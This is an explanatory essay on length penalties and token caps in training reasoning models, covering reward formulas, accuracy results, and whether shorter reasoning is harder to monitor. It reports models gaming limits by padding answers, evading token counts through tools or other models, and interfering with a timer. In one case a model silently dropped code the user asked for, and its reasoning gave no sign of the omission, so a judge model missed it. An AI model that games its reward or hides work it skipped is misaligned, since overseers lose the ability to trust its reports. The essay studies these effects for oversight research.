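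A weakness of the limit per question is that the model's own answers determine it. If the model wrote longer solutions after thinking, the limit would rise and leave room for more hidden reasoning. Training gives the model little incentive to do this, because a long solution after a thinking phase still earns 1 point, and any benefit goes to the other attempts at the question, which training compares with this one. But an agent that planned across attempts could gain from padding its solutions, just as it could from editing any other limit.

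This repair combines a price and a cap. The price is a bonus that depends on the marker, and the cap voids the bonus when the marker is wrong. The cap works because it counts the tokens the marker misses. Charging for those tokens can also help. AutoThink's third stage slightly reduces the reward for correct answers as their full length increases, and after that stage non-thinking answers on AIME24 were 42 percent shorter than after the second. The cap had a larger effect, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

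Later methods differ on whether to reward a model separately for skipping its thinking. *When2Think* (2026) began with a separate bonus for non-thinking answers, but larger bonuses tended to lower accuracy, so the method now uses one efficiency bonus for correct answers, with or without thinking. *AdaptR1* (2026), which trains models to answer questions in several rounds, still rewards each round in which the model skips its thinking. It limits the total bonus and gives it only if the answer is good enough. These conditions stop a model from gaining by skipping all its thinking and answering badly, but they don't detect reasoning that has moved elsewhere.

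### A charge on every token

If the meter counts every token, it no longer matters which part of the output contains the reasoning. Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette (2025) introduced a widely used charge of this kind in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*. The model answers each question several times, and each answer receives

reward = correct × (1 − α · f(z)), where z = (length − mean length) / standard deviation.

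"Correct" is 1 or 0, the mean and standard deviation are those of the lengths of correct answers to the same question, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The function f(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) rises from near 0 for very short answers to near 1 for very long ones. With α at 0.4, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.80. A correct answer one standard deviation shorter gets 0.89, and one that is a standard deviation longer gets 0.71.

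A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, and a correct one always earns more than 0.6, so the model never gains by giving up accuracy on a question it can answer. A flat penalty per token would not ensure this. If the model lost 0.1 points for every thousand tokens, it would score higher by writing nothing than by solving a problem that needed 12,000 tokens.

The length penalty has no target length. If every answer becomes half as long, the rewards stay the same, and training continues to favour the shorter correct answers. The penalty per token rises as answers become more similar in length. For an answer of average length, it is about α/4 divided by the standard deviation of the lengths. At an α of 0.4, that is 0.1 points per thousand tokens if the standard deviation is 1,000 tokens, and 1 point per thousand if it is 100. Unlike the speedup ratio used for GPU code, the reward can't exceed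 1.

The training program counts the tokens after the model has written them. A model that answers questions by itself can lower the count only by writing less, because it has no access to the counter and every token it writes adds to the total. An agent with tools could instead write a short program that runs for an hour, or pass the reasoning to another model, and a count of its own tokens would include neither the program's computation nor the other model's tokens.

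### What gives way when length falls

With tampering ruled out, the remaining responses are real savings and worse output, and Gan and colleagues found both when they tested the models that Arora and Zanette had released. Training the small model with no charge cut its average length from 12,736 tokens to 9,456 and raised its accuracy slightly, from 37.0 to 38.2 percent. With the strongest charge they tested, the length fell to 6,039 tokens and accuracy to 33.2 percent. A larger model lost less accuracy, falling from 53.9 to 51.2 percent as its answers shortened from 8,604 to 6,910 tokens.

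They also tested a hard cap, ThinkPrune, which cuts off each training answer at a fixed number of tokens and gives no reward for unfinished answers. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, it produced a small model whose answers also averaged 6,039 tokens after the limit was removed. But this model answered 36.7 percent of questions correctly, 3.5 points more than the model with the strongest charge.

| | Original model | Strongest charge | Limit of 4,000 tokens |
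|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24, tokens | 16,865 | 9,467 | 8,154 |
| AIME24, correct | 28.6% | 28.9% | 29.2% |
| Minerva, tokens | 7,490 | 1,444 | 3,353 |
| Minerva, correct | 26.2% | 19.7% | 28.3% |

The charge did the most damage on Minerva, the set of questions on which the original model writes its shortest answers. This may be because the formula compares each answer only with other answers to the same question, so the pressure to shorten answers is as strong on questions that need 1,500 tokens as on those that need 15,000. A limit of 4,000 tokens doesn't affect answers shorter than that. The two models had different training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of using a charge instead of a limit. It also doesn't show that prices in general do worse, since a fixed price per token would penalize short answers less than this charge does.

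Worse output is harder to notice on tasks that the training reward never checked. In a short project in early 2026, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on mathematics problems with a version of the same charge. Its mathematics did not get noticeably worse in their rough checks. They then gave it a text of about 2,500 tokens with one spelling mistake, "independant", and asked it to count the mistakes. The original model was right in 94 of 100 attempts, usually by going through the text word by word. The model trained with the charge was right in 84. In half of its failures, it started with a plan to check whole paragraphs instead, and then reported no mistakes.

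A difference this large would arise by chance about 2 times in 100. The researchers compared the trained model with the original, not with a model trained on the same problems without a charge, so some of the decline may come from the mathematics training itself. When they told the trained model to work step by step, it went back to checking each word, so it could still use the longer method, but training had made the shorter one its default.

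They found a subtler shortcut in programming. They asked a model with even stronger training to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block. It made the change correctly but often stopped copying soon afterwards and left out the functions that followed, so a user who pasted the result over the old file would lose working code. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later function also needed editing, the model's performance recovered completely. It had been saving tokens by not repeating code the user already had.

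The model trained with the charge was otherwise much the same as a version trained without it. A judge model compared their answers to 100 requests from real users and found similar rates of confident errors, confusion and missing information.

### Whether shorter reasoning reveals less

The thinking phase is also evidence of what a model is doing, as o3's was in METR's speed task. People or programs that read it can sometimes catch an agent interfering with its timer. A charge on every token could lead the agent to leave out the sentences that would have revealed the interference. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, lists length penalties among the reasons to expect reasoning to become harder to monitor. It followed two of OpenAI's large training runs and found no material decline in monitorability on average. But on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning,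 their reasoning became shorter and revealed less. That result is for training as a whole, so it does not isolate the effect of a length penalty.

Experiments that vary the penalty have produced conflicting results. They use a test in which a model answers a multiple-choice question, then sees it again with a hint such as a Stanford professor's opinion. When the model switches to the hinted answer, researchers call its reasoning *faithful* if it discloses the hint's influence. Arora and Zanette reported that their length penalty made reasoning less faithful. The 2026 project instead found that faithfulness rose as the penalty shortened the reasoning in Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model and the models that Arora and Zanette had trained.

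The two results partly concern the same models, so the difference must lie mostly in the measure. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The 2026 project used another language model to judge whether the reasoning described the answer as depending on the hint. Suppose a model writes that the professor favours B but that it must think for itself, and then answers B. Only the first measure counts this as faithful. When the 2026 researchers applied the word search to the older models, they nearly reproduced the original figures for all but one. They also found that the rates changed considerably with the hint's position in the prompt.

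The penalty seems to make a model mention a hint less often but rely on it more openly when it does follow one. Shorter reasoning only partly explains this greater openness. Among answers of similar length, those from the model with the stronger penalty were still more often faithful, and the researchers estimated that about 59 percent of the improvement came from something else, which they could not identify. The trained model was also more likely to admit using the hint when asked afterwards.

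Neither measure fully meets an operator's needs. A bare mention of the professor may help a monitor even if the model denies being influenced, because it shows the monitor where to look. If so, Arora and Zanette's decline is a real loss. Following a hint is also easy to disclose, and the training gave the models no reason to conceal it. A model that has learned it is penalized for stopping a timer does have a reason to conceal doing so.

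In the programming task, the model saved tokens by leaving out work the user had asked for, which is closer to the behaviour that would worry an operator. The researchers had a judge model check its reasoning for signs of the omission. The judge found none, because the model had not written down its decision to stop early.
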